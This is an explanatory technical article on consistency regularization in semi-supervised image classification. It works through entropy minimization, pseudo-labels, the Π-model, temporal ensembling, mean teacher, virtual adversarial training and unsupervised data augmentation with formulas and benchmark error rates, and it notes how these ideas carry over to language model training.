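# Consistency regularization in semi-supervised learning and its descendants in language model training

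## Learning from examples that have no labels

Consistency regularization is a machine learning technique for training a model on unlabelled examples, which come without correct answers. The model receives two versions of the same input, such as a photograph and a slightly shifted copy, and a penalty grows with the difference between its two predictions. The penalty needs no correct answer because it only compares the predictions with each other. Researchers developed the technique for image classification, mostly between 2014 and 2020, alongside a close relative, pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions as if they were the answers. Both are forms of semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Language model researchers have since adopted the idea of consistency regularization under a broader name, consistency training.

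### Classifiers, labels and cross-entropy

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, dog and truck. The label of an input is its correct class. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. For each input, the network produces a predicted distribution, which is a set of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. A blurry picture might get 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is the usual measure of its confidence.

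Supervised training adjusts the parameters until the predicted distributions fit the labels. The standard measure of misfit is cross-entropy. With $K$ classes, a target $y$ and a predicted distribution $p$, it is

$$H(y, p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k .$$

For an ordinary label, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, so the sum reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. If the blurry picture does show a cat, the loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. If the network had given "cat" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6, so confident errors produce the largest losses. The formula also works when $y$ is another predicted distribution, which doesn't come from a person and may spread probability over several classes. Much of semi-supervised learning depends on this.

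Labels take time and money to produce, while unlabelled recordings, sentences and scans are abundant. *Semi-Supervised Learning Tutorial* (Zhu, 2007) describes a collection of telephone conversations in which each hour of speech took 400 hours to transcribe sound by sound, and a Chinese grammar corpus that took two years for 4,000 sentences. In medicine, a single label can require costly machinery and the judgement of several experts (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning*). Larger models have not removed the problem, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) still describes labelling in specialized scientific fields as often prohibitively expensive.

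### When unlabelled inputs can help

A classifier has to learn which label goes with which input, but an unlabelled example contains only the input. *Semi-Supervised Learning*, a volume that Chapelle and colleagues edited in 2006, uses two distributions to describe when such examples can help. Unlabelled inputs provide information about $p(x)$, how common different inputs are, while the classifier needs $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input. Unlabelled inputs are therefore useful only if $p(x)$ carries information about $p(y|x)$, which is an assumption about the world.

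The smoothness assumption is that two inputs close together in a dense region should have the same label. It follows that two inputs far apart should also share a label if a dense path connects them. For classification, this becomes the cluster assumption, which is that inputs in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through sparse regions, since a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster. *Semi-Supervised Learning* illustrates this with handwritten digits, where a shape on the boundary between 0 and 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

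A one-dimensional example, adapted from Zhu, illustrates the assumption. Inputs are points on a line, with a labelled negative example at −1 and a labelled positive example at +1. Given only these two, the natural boundary is halfway between them, at 0. Suppose we also have a few hundred unlabelled points, which form two clumps centred on −0.5 and 1.5, with hardly any points around 0.5. If each clump is one class, the unlabelled points place the boundary in the gap at 0.5, and the two labels show which side is positive. A new point at 0.2 is then classified as negative instead of positive.

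The effect can be more dramatic in two dimensions. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) illustrates this with a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, each with three labelled points. These six points do little to determine the shape of the boundary. The unlabelled points trace the crescents, so a boundary that stays in the empty space between them has to bend.

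The method can fail if the true boundary runs through the middle of a clump. The unlabelled points then push the learned boundary away from the right place, and adding more of them strengthens this effect. Mey and Loog (2019) warn in their survey of the theory, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, that unlabelled data can lower performance when the assumptions do not hold.

### Self-training, entropy minimization and pseudo-labels

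Self-training is the oldest way to use unlabelled inputs. In 1965 Scudder analysed a machine that learned to detect an unknown pattern, both with a teacher who supplied the right answers and "using its own output instead of a teacher". The machine converged to the best possible detector only with the teacher, but Scudder found that it performed almost as well without one in any practical case.

In its usual form, self-training is a loop around an ordinary supervised method:

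1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Apply it to the unlabelled ones and select those on which it is most confident.
3. Add these to the training set, with the predicted classes as their labels.
4. Train again, and repeat until no suitable examples remain.

A label that a model produces this way is a pseudo-label. It is hard if it names a single class and soft if it is a probability distribution. The selection in step 2 matters because, as Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-Training*, a classifier that labelled everything in the first round would produce a successor that performs the same. Selecting by confidence again relies on the cluster assumption, since it assumes that most mistakes lie near the boundary. It also assumes that the classifier's confidence is informative even when it was trained on only a handful of true labels. Zhu's list of the method's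 disadvantages begins with the danger that "early mistakes could reinforce themselves."

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* replaced the loop with a single term in the loss. The paper starts from the usual statistical method, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. A labelled input contributes the logarithm of its label's probability. An unlabelled input could belong to any class, so it contributes the logarithm of the sum of all the class probabilities. That sum is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so unlabelled inputs have no effect unless the modeller makes a further assumption.

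Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that classes overlap little, so that nearly every input has one clear class. The entropy of a predicted distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how uncertain the prediction is. For two classes, it is 0.69 at fifty-fifty and about 0.06 at 99 to 1. Entropy minimization adds the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled inputs to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ, which rewards confident predictions. This pushes the decision boundary into sparse regions, where few inputs are close enough to it to have uncertain predictions. They also showed that a version of self-training is the special case λ = 1, and that a smaller weight limits the influence of the unlabelled data.

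In their experiments on artificial data with two classes, each forming one cluster in 50 dimensions, a linear classifier trained on the labelled points alone had an average error of 14.9%. Entropy minimization lowered that to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for the same classifier with every label known. The gain was larger where the classes were well separated. They then deliberately broke the assumption by running the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. A competing method that modelled the clusters directly got steadily worse as the number of unlabelled points grew. Entropy minimization did about as well as training on the labelled points alone, because they chose λ by testing candidate values on labelled points held back from training, which set it close to zero. This safeguard requires true labels, so a method that has none cannot use it.

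Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought the idea to deep neural networks in a simple form. At every update, the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image becomes its pseudo-label, and the loss is computed as if this were the true label. A weight α(t) controls how much pseudo-labels count at time t. In the basic version, it stays at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data) so that the network learns from true labels first, then rises steadily to 3 by epoch 600. With 100 labelled images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the test error from 21.89% to 16.15%.

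Lee argued that this amounts to entropy minimization, since training towards a single class makes predictions more confident. In a run with 600 labels, the average entropy on the unlabelled digits fell from 0.035 to 0.007, and error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lower entropy does not guarantee lower error, however, because a prediction can have almost no entropy and still be wrong.

### The general objective

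Consistency regularization fits the same mould of a supervised loss with an extra term for unlabelled inputs. Yang and colleagues write the objective of deep semi-supervised learning in a general form that also allows for further penalties. With a consistency loss as the only extra term, it becomes

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_L|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_L} H\big(y, p_\theta(x)\big) \;+\; w\,\frac{1}{|D_U|}\sum_{x\in D_U} d\big(q(x), p_\theta(\hat{x})\big).$$

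θ is the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(x)$ is its predicted distribution on input $x$. $D_L$ is the set of labelled examples, $D_U$ is the set of unlabelled inputs, and the vertical bars denote the size of each set. The first term is the average cross-entropy on labelled examples. In the second term, $\hat{x}$ is a perturbed version of $x$, $q(x)$ is the target for the prediction on $\hat{x}$, and $d$ measures the distance between two distributions. The weight $w$ sets how much agreement counts relative to the true labels.

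Ouali and colleagues list several common choices for $d$. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the class probabilities, so it is 0.04 for predictions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the cross-entropy between the two distributions minus the entropy of the first, and it is zero only when they are identical. Such a penalty should help if the cluster assumption holds, meaning that sparse regions separate the classes. A small perturbation will then rarely carry an input across the true boundary, so a change in the prediction suggests that the learned boundary is too close to the input.

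There are more ways to choose $q$. In the Π-model, one of the simplest methods, $q$ is the same network's prediction on another noisy pass. If $q is the network's most probable class and $d$ is cross-entropy, the second term becomes pseudo-labelling, which is why the two techniques are easy to combine. In every case, a model can satisfy the second term alone by giving the same answer to every input, a trivial solution known as collapse. The labelled examples in the first term prevent this if they are given enough weight.

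### Two image benchmarks

Most of the image research reports results on the same two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains images of single digits taken from photographs of house numbers. Both are fully labelled, so researchers simulate a shortage of labels by discarding most of them, typically keeping 4,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for SVHN.

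In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) compared several methods on the same network and put equal effort into tuning each.

| Test error | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |

The gains are real, but smaller than earlier papers suggested. One of those papers reported 34.85% error on CIFAR-10 without unlabelled data, and much of its apparent improvement came from that weak baseline. Later methods did much better. The best result Kage and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels is 96.88% accuracy, or about 3% error, with the same type of network.

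The benchmarks are also easier than most practical problems because their unlabelled images come from the same ten classes as the labelled ones, which is seldom guaranteed in practice. Oliver and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to recognize ten particular faces and adds a large set of photographs of strangers, almost none of which has a correct label among the ten. They found that such a mismatch can degrade performance substantially.

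### How language models learn

A language model is a neural network that takes text and predicts a distribution over the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text with cross-entropy, using the token that actually comes next as the label, so nobody has to label the text. Developers then train the model further to change its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token, again with cross-entropy. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The reward may come from people's preferences, from a second model trained to imitate those preferences, or from a check against a known solution. To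 generate an answer, the model typically draws a token at random from its predicted distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Sampling several answers means running this procedure several times on the same prompt, and the answers can differ. On an arithmetic problem, eight samples might end in 42 five times and in other numbers three times, and this split serves roughly the same purpose as a classifier's predicted distribution.

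After pretraining, labels are scarce again. Prompts are easy to collect, but good answers to hard questions require experts, and for some questions nobody has a reliable answer to check against. Letting a model supply the targets is as tempting here as it was for images, and it carries the same risk. A target that comes from the model itself may repeat an error that a true label would correct, and training on that target can make the model more confident in the mistake, an effect known in this literature as confirmation bias.

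## Where the target comes from: the Π-model, temporal ensembling and mean teacher

Consistency regularization methods differ mainly in how they produce the target, $q(x)$ in the general objective. The earliest methods used a second prediction by the same network. Later ones averaged many past predictions, and then many past versions of the network, to get targets that are less noisy and more often right. The model or copy that supplies the target is usually called the teacher, and the one that learns to match it is called the student. In the simplest methods, one network is both.

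### The first consistency losses

Comparing two predictions on the same image is useful only if they can differ, and both augmentation and dropout can make them differ. Augmentation changes the image in a way that should leave the correct answer unchanged, for instance by shifting it slightly. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal values, often half of them, to zero on every pass during training, so the network gives a slightly different prediction each time it processes the same image.

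Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, treated the thinned-out networks that dropout produces as variants of one parent model and penalized disagreement between them. With 600 labelled MNIST digits, the penalty cut test error from 7.59% with noise alone to 2.44%.

Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015) introduced the Γ-model in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*. It processes each input twice, once cleanly and once with noise, and learns to recover the clean pass's top-layer values from the noisy pass's. This would be easiest if the values were the same for every input, so the network rescales its values across each batch to prevent that.

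In *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016) passed each image through the network four or five times and summed the squared differences between all pairs of predictions. Because agreement alone permits trivial solutions, they added a second loss that pushes each prediction towards a single class.

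### The Π-model

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, reduced the idea to two passes, both noisy, and compared the final class probabilities directly. Their Π-model repeats the following steps for each batch of 100 images:

1. Augment every image at random and run it through the network with dropout, which gives a prediction $z$.
2. Do the same again with fresh augmentation and fresh dropout, which gives a second prediction $\tilde{z}$.
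3. For the images that have labels, compute the cross-entropy between the label and $z$.
4. For all images, labelled or not, compute the squared difference between $z$ and $\tilde{z}$, divided by the number of classes $C$.
5. Multiply the result of step 4 by a weight $w(t)$, add it to the cross-entropy, and update the network to lower the total.

The consistency loss for one image is therefore

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\lVert z - \tilde{z} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} (z_k - \tilde{z}_k)^2 .$$

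Suppose there are two classes and the two passes give (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). The differences are 0.2 and −0.2, their squares add up to 0.08, and dividing by two gives a loss of 0.04. Training pulls the two predictions towards each other whichever class is correct, so if the second class is correct, the first prediction gets better and the second gets worse.

The loss can be positive even when both passes predict the same class. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), which both favor the first class, it is 0.09, more than twice as large as in the first example. Laine and Aila regarded matching the probabilities as a much stronger requirement than matching only the predicted class.

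The weight $w(t)$ starts close to zero and rises over the first 80 of 300 epochs, a schedule known as a ramp-up:

$$w(t) = w_{\max}\, e^{-5(1-T)^2},$$

where $T$ goes from 0 to 1 over those 80 epochs. The weight is 0.7% of its maximum at the start, 29% at epoch 40 and 100% from epoch 80. If each term of the loss is an average over its own examples, as in the general objective, the maximum was 100 in nearly all their Π-model runs. An average disagreement of 0.04 then adds 4 to the loss at full weight, but only about 0.03 at the start. For comparison, the cross-entropy for the blurry picture of a cat was 0.36.

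Laine and Aila found it very important to ramp up the consistency term slowly enough. Otherwise, they warned, the network easily gets stuck in a degenerate solution that does not classify the data meaningfully. This is probably because, before a new network can tell the classes apart, the quickest way to lower a large consistency loss is to give every image the same prediction. The consistency term then resists any change that would separate the images again. A slow ramp-up lets the network first learn some differences between classes from the true labels. Lee's schedule for pseudo-labels had the same purpose.

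On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the Π-model had an error of 12.36%, compared with 34.85% for the same network trained without unlabelled images. Oliver and colleagues later criticized this baseline as weak. Sajjadi and colleagues used a different network and a wider range of augmentations. Their baseline error was only 13.60%, and their consistency loss lowered it to 11.29%. Much of what looks like the effect of unlabelled data can therefore come from the network and the augmentation. Augmentation also helped the Π-model more than the purely supervised network in Laine and Aila's experiments, where shifting and flipping the images lowered the error by 4.2 percentage points for the Π-model and 0.7 for the supervised network.

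### Temporal ensembling: averaging past predictions

The target in the Π-model is a single prediction from a network with half of its values switched off in several layers, so it is noisy. Averaging several predictions reduces the noise, but computing many of them for every update would be slow. Temporal ensembling, the second method in Laine and Aila's paper, reuses predictions that the network has already made. It stores a running total $Z$ for each training image and updates it after every epoch with the latest prediction $z$:

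$$Z \leftarrow \alpha Z + (1-\alpha)\,z, \qquad \tilde{z} = \frac{Z}{1-\alpha^t}.$$

This is an exponential moving average (EMA), in which older values count for steadily less. Laine and Aila set α to 0.6, so the newest prediction has weight 0.4, the one before it 0.24 and the one before that 0.144. Dividing by $1-\alpha^t$, where $t$ is the number of epochs so far, corrects for $Z$ starting at zero. If the network predicts (0.7, 0.3) for an image in the first epoch, $Z$ is (0.28, 0.12), and dividing by 0.4 restores the original prediction. If it predicts (0.5, 0.5) in the second epoch, the target becomes (0.575, 0.425), which is closer to the newer prediction.

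The target now comes from storage, so each image needs only one pass per update and training is about twice as fast. Training also treats the target as a constant (called stop-gradient), so the update only moves the student's prediction towards the target. However, the method has to store a set of class probabilities for every training image.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, temporal ensembling barely improved on the Π-model, with 12.16% error against 12.36%. The gain was clearer on SVHN with 500 labels, at 5.12% against 6.65%. Temporal ensembling also benefited more from extra unlabelled data. Laine and Aila took all 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and added 500,000 random unlabelled photographs from the internet. The Π-model's error fell only from 26.32% to 25.79%, while temporal ensembling's fell from 26.30% to 23.62%. Most of the added photographs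 belonged to none of the hundred classes, and restricting them to matching classes brought no further improvement. Oliver and colleagues found that unlabelled images from mismatched classes did harm, but Laine and Aila's network depended far less on unlabelled images because it had a label for every image in the original dataset.

They also tested the effect of unreliable labels by replacing a fraction of the SVHN training labels with random ones. Ordinary supervised training lost accuracy even when the fraction was small. Temporal ensembling was almost unaffected when half of the labels were random, and still classified over 90% of the test images correctly when 80% were.

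Their explanation is that the consistency term smooths the network's predictions around every image and so merges similar images into clusters, while the surplus of correct labels in each cluster determines its class. If 80% of the labels are drawn evenly from the ten digits, a tenth of those are right by chance, so about 28% of all labels are correct and each wrong digit accounts for about 8%. The correct digit is therefore the most common label by a wide margin, as long as the errors don't favour one particular wrong digit. The test also required a much larger consistency weight, and Laine and Aila set $w_{\max}$ to 3,000 when at least half of the labels were random, compared with 30 in most of their other runs of temporal ensembling.

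### Mean teacher: averaging past weights

Temporal ensembling updates each target only once per epoch. On a very large dataset, an epoch can take so long that the targets are badly out of date, and on a continuous stream of new images there is no second epoch at all. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, solved this by averaging the network's parameters, also called weights, instead of its predictions. Their method, mean teacher, keeps two copies of the network. Ordinary training updates the student's weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$, and the teacher's weights $\theta'_t$ follow as an EMA:

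$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t .$$

The two copies process each image under different noise. The consistency loss is the squared difference between their predictions, with a stop-gradient on the teacher's side, so the teacher changes only through the averaging. Because this happens after every batch, the teacher can provide an up-to-date target even for an image the network has never processed. Some training methods for language models use similar slow-moving teachers.

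The decay α determines how far back the average reaches. Every step multiplies the contribution of an old state by α, so after $n$ steps it has shrunk by a factor of $\alpha^n$. It has halved when $\alpha^n = 1/2$, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \alpha}.$$

The average loses half of its old content in about 69 steps when α = 0.99 and about 693 steps when α = 0.999. In the SVHN experiments, one pass through the unlabelled images took roughly 740 steps, so even the slower average reached this point in less than an epoch.

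On SVHN, Tarvainen and Valpola set α to 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps, the ramp-up period, and to 0.999 afterwards. The student improves quickly during ramp-up, so a long average would keep old, inaccurate weights in the teacher. Once the student's progress slows, a longer average gives a better teacher. Switching values helped training converge reliably with 250 labels. On CIFAR-10, they used 0.999 throughout with the same type of network.

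The following table gives their results, except that the row for temporal ensembling comes from Laine and Aila, who used a similar network.

| Test error | CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 250 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 46.43% | 20.66% | 27.77% | 12.32% |
| Π-model | 27.36% | 13.20% | 9.69% | 4.95% |
| Temporal ensembling | – | 12.16% | – | 4.42% |
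| Mean teacher | 21.55% | 12.31% | 4.35% | 3.95% |

A better teacher helps most when labels are scarce. With 250 labels on SVHN, mean teacher made less than half as many errors as the Π-model, and fewer than temporal ensembling made with 1,000 labels. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, mean teacher and temporal ensembling had about the same error rate, and the Π-model's was about one percentage point higher. When every image had a label, mean teacher and the Π-model both had 2.50% error on SVHN.

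Oliver and colleagues found the same pattern. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, mean teacher's error was 5.65%, about 1.5 points below the Π-model's. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it was 15.87%, half a point below the Π-model's, which is no larger than the variation between runs. The choice of network had a larger effect on CIFAR-10, where Tarvainen and Valpola reduced mean teacher's error from 12.31% to 6.28% by replacing their 13-layer network with a more modern 26-layer one.

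### What mean teacher depends on

Tarvainen and Valpola then varied one setting at a time on SVHN with 250 labels. Even with averaging, the method still needed noise, and it performed poorly with neither augmentation nor dropout. Adding random pixel noise made no difference when augmentation was already in use. Adding dropout to the teacher helped only marginally when the student already had it, so noise matters more in the student.

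Good values of the consistency weight and the decay α each spanned roughly a factor of ten, and performance fell quickly outside that range. A decay of zero makes the teacher identical to the current student, giving a version of the Π-model. If the consistency weight is too large, disagreeing with the teacher adds more to the loss than misclassifying a labelled image, and the student stops learning anything new, a problem Tarvainen and Valpola called confirmation bias.

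Another experiment may explain why the ramp-up is necessary. The network had two outputs, one trained on the labels and the other on consistency, with a penalty for differences between them. When the penalty was too weak, the method performed badly, presumably because what the network learned from unlabelled images had little effect on the classification output. With a moderate penalty, the method worked well without any ramp-up. This suggests that the ramp-up protects the classification output from poor targets early in training, and that a looser connection between the two outputs can also protect it.

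Tarvainen and Valpola also compared squared error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which seems the more natural measure for probabilities. Squared error gave better results, and Laine and Aila had also found it slightly better than cross-entropy. Tarvainen and Valpola suggested that squared error did better because neural networks tend to be overconfident and it in effect discounts the teacher's confidence, but they did not test this.

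### Many solutions fit the same data

Even a good target does not determine a single classifier. In *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels for 180 epochs and compared each network's predictions at epochs 170 and 180. With labels alone, the predictions differed on 3.9% of the test images. With mean teacher, they differed on 6.1%, and with the Π-model on 7.1%. The consistency loss also kept producing large updates until the end. Training was still moving between many classifiers that were about equally accurate but disagreed on particular images.

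Part of the explanation lies in what a consistency loss rewards. Athiwaratkun and colleagues analysed a simplified Π-model that adds a small amount of random noise, $\epsilon z$, to the input of one pass and leaves the other unchanged. (Here $z$ is the noise and $f(x)$ the prediction.) If $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input value, then the prediction changes by about $\epsilon J z$. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

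$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\lVert f(x+\epsilon z) - f(x)\rVert^2 \approx \epsilon^2\,\lVert J\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries in the table. Lowering this loss makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. The same calculation with noise in the weights shows that the predictions also become less sensitive to the weights. The weights can then move a long way without raising the loss much, so the acceptable solutions form a broad, flat region.

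Measurements on the full methods partly confirmed this. Along the line between the weights at epochs 170 and 180, the region of low error was much wider for the Π-model and mean teacher than for supervised training. But the widths were similar along random directions, so the extra flatness appears mainly in the directions that training follows.

This geometry also explains why averaging weights helps. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, all but about 0.003% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, and a neural network can have millions of weights. Training is therefore likely to stop near the edge of the flat region, where a small shift between training and test images can raise the error. The average of several points around the edge is closer to the centre. When Athiwaratkun and colleagues averaged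 the weights of pairs of networks from the same run, the error was 1.2 percentage points lower than the pair's average error. Averaging the two networks' predictions lowered it by 0.9 points and required running both.

Averaging weights in mean teacher could help both by producing a better classifier and by giving the student better targets. To separate these effects, Athiwaratkun and colleagues kept an EMA of the weights in the Π-model without using it as a teacher. With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, this lowered the error only from 21.85% to 21.70%, while mean teacher reached 18.78%. Most of the benefit therefore came from feeding the average back into training. Tarvainen and Valpola had also found that when they cut this feedback, the student learned more slowly and began to overfit earlier.

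An EMA adds little late in training because it gives most weight to recent states, which by then are similar to one another. Athiwaratkun and colleagues instead took an equal average of weights from many points near the end of training, while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate to spread the points out. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, this reduced the Π-model's error from 12.64% to 10.07% and mean teacher's from 11.41% to 9.05%, although these runs lasted 1,200 epochs instead of 180. With the larger 26-layer network, the Π-model reached 5.0%, slightly ahead of mean teacher. These averages did not affect the targets, so they improved the final classifier by cancelling differences between the solutions, but not errors that all of the solutions shared.

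Later work supports this account of the EMA teacher. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) found that averaged weights perform well early in training. They consider this part of the reason averaged models succeed as teachers. Averaged models were also more robust to wrong labels and more consistent in their predictions.

Teacher–student training is still widely used, but according to *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student* (2026), methods that push the student to generalize more strongly also make the teacher fit the data less closely, because the teacher's weights follow the student's. This makes the pseudo-labels worse, which limits how strong those methods can be. A student could benefit from stronger methods if its pseudo-labels came from a source that didn't depend on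 its weights.

Targets can also come from several different models. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that unlabelled data could still improve vision models pretrained on millions of images, but only with a method designed for such models. The paper's method is a form of self-training that combines the pseudo-labels of several pretrained models.

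## Which changes to an input should leave the answer unchanged

A better teacher improves the target, but every consistency loss also assumes that the two versions of an input have the same correct answer. When they don't, the loss trains the model to give the same answer to both anyway, and an unlabelled example has no label to correct the error. The type of change also greatly affects accuracy. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10 and the same type of network, mean teacher had an error of 47%, compared with about 5% for a method with stronger augmentation.

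### Valid augmentation

*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) calls an augmentation valid if every variant it can produce has the same correct label as the original. The correct label of an unlabelled input is unknown, so people have to judge in advance which augmentations are valid for the task.

A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so mirroring preserves the label when the task is to sort images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It would change the label if the task were to tell which way the cat is facing. With handwritten digits, the effect depends on the digit. A mirrored 8 is still an 8, but a mirrored 3 is not a digit, and a mirrored 2 drawn with straight lines is a 5. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar (2019), in *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, describe horizontal flips as useful on CIFAR-10 but not label-preserving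 on MNIST or SVHN. The strength of the change also matters, since a 6 rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it is a 9. According to their survey, every image operation changes the label at some strength.

A single word can decide the answer, so a paraphrase that turns "the film is not good" into "the film is good" is invalid for a classifier that predicts whether a review is positive, though it is valid for one that predicts what kind of product the review is about. Automatic paraphrases often come from back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, and translation systems can lose negations. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) found that leaving the negation untranslated was the most significant type of error, although deeper networks handled negation better. In *It's not a Non-Issue*,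 Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) tested 17 translation directions and found that negation lowered quality by more than 60% in some cases.

*NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of text transformations, includes back-translation and a transformation that deletes negations to reverse the meaning. A consistency loss that used the second transformation would train a model to give the same answer to a statement and its opposite. Language model researchers must likewise decide which cues in a prompt should not change the answer.

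### Virtual adversarial training

One way to keep a change valid is to make it very small. Small random changes are a weak test, however, because a network can be insensitive in most directions and very sensitive in a few. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) describe in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore looks for the small change that does the most damage:

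$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x+r)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the change to the input, ε is its maximum size and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The consistency loss penalizes the divergence between the predictions on $x$ and $x + r^{*}$, with a stop-gradient on the prediction for $x$. No label is necessary, because the search only measures how far the prediction moves.

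An exact search would be too slow, so the method approximates it. At $r = 0$ the two predictions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so its slope is zero and gives no direction to follow. The method therefore starts by moving the input a tiny distance in a random direction. It then calculates which further change would increase the divergence fastest and scales that change to size ε. Repeating the calculation would bring the result closer to the true worst case, but Miyato and colleagues found one round sufficient.

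On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and no other augmentation, the worst-case changes gave an error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for random ones. On MNIST with 100 labels, the errors were 1.36% and 6.81%, respectively. Oliver and colleagues also found that using worst-case changes worked better than mean teacher on CIFAR-10, with an error of 13.86%, or 13.13% with entropy minimization added.

Words can't change by a small amount, so *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applies the changes to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. It keeps the embeddings at a fixed scale because the network could otherwise make the changes negligible by using very large numbers. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 labelled training examples, error fell from 7.39% to 5.91%. The changed embeddings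 no longer correspond to real words, and such small changes never connect two sentences that express the same opinion in different words.

### Unsupervised data augmentation

Xie and colleagues instead made the changes large and realistic. Their method, unsupervised data augmentation (UDA), takes the best augmentations from supervised training and uses them in a consistency loss. For one unlabelled input, the loss is

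$$H\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(x),\; p_\theta(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the augmented version and $\tilde\theta$ is a copy of the current parameters under a stop-gradient. Using the prediction on the original as the target makes sense because the original is usually easier to classify than a distorted copy. In most experiments, Xie and colleagues simply added this loss to the cross-entropy on labelled examples with a weight of 1.

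For images, UDA uses RandAugment, which picks two operations at random from a list of 15 that includes rotation, shearing, contrast changes and blanking out a patch. It applies each chosen operation with 50% probability, at a random strength. For text, UDA translates each example from English into French and back. The translation model samples its words, and a temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0, the paraphrases were valid but all identical, while at 1 they were very diverse but barely readable. Temperatures between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best, giving varied paraphrases at some risk of changing the label.

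Back-translation gives little control over which words it keeps, which matters when a few keywords determine a text's topic. For topic classification, UDA therefore replaces uninformative words and keeps those that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere.

Two further steps change the target. Confidence masking drops an unlabelled example from the loss unless the highest probability in its prediction exceeds a threshold β, which was 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Sharpening makes the remaining targets more confident by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With both steps, the loss on a batch $B$ of unlabelled inputs is

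$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k p_{\tilde\theta}(x)_k > \beta\Big]\; H\big(p^{\text{sharp}}_{\tilde\theta}(x),\; p_\theta(\hat{x})\big),$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With τ = 0.4, the value on CIFAR-10, a prediction of (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) becomes a target of about (0.994, 0.005, 0.001). A prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is below the threshold and has no effect. Sharpening has the same purpose as entropy minimization, and it brings UDA close to training on hard pseudo-labels.

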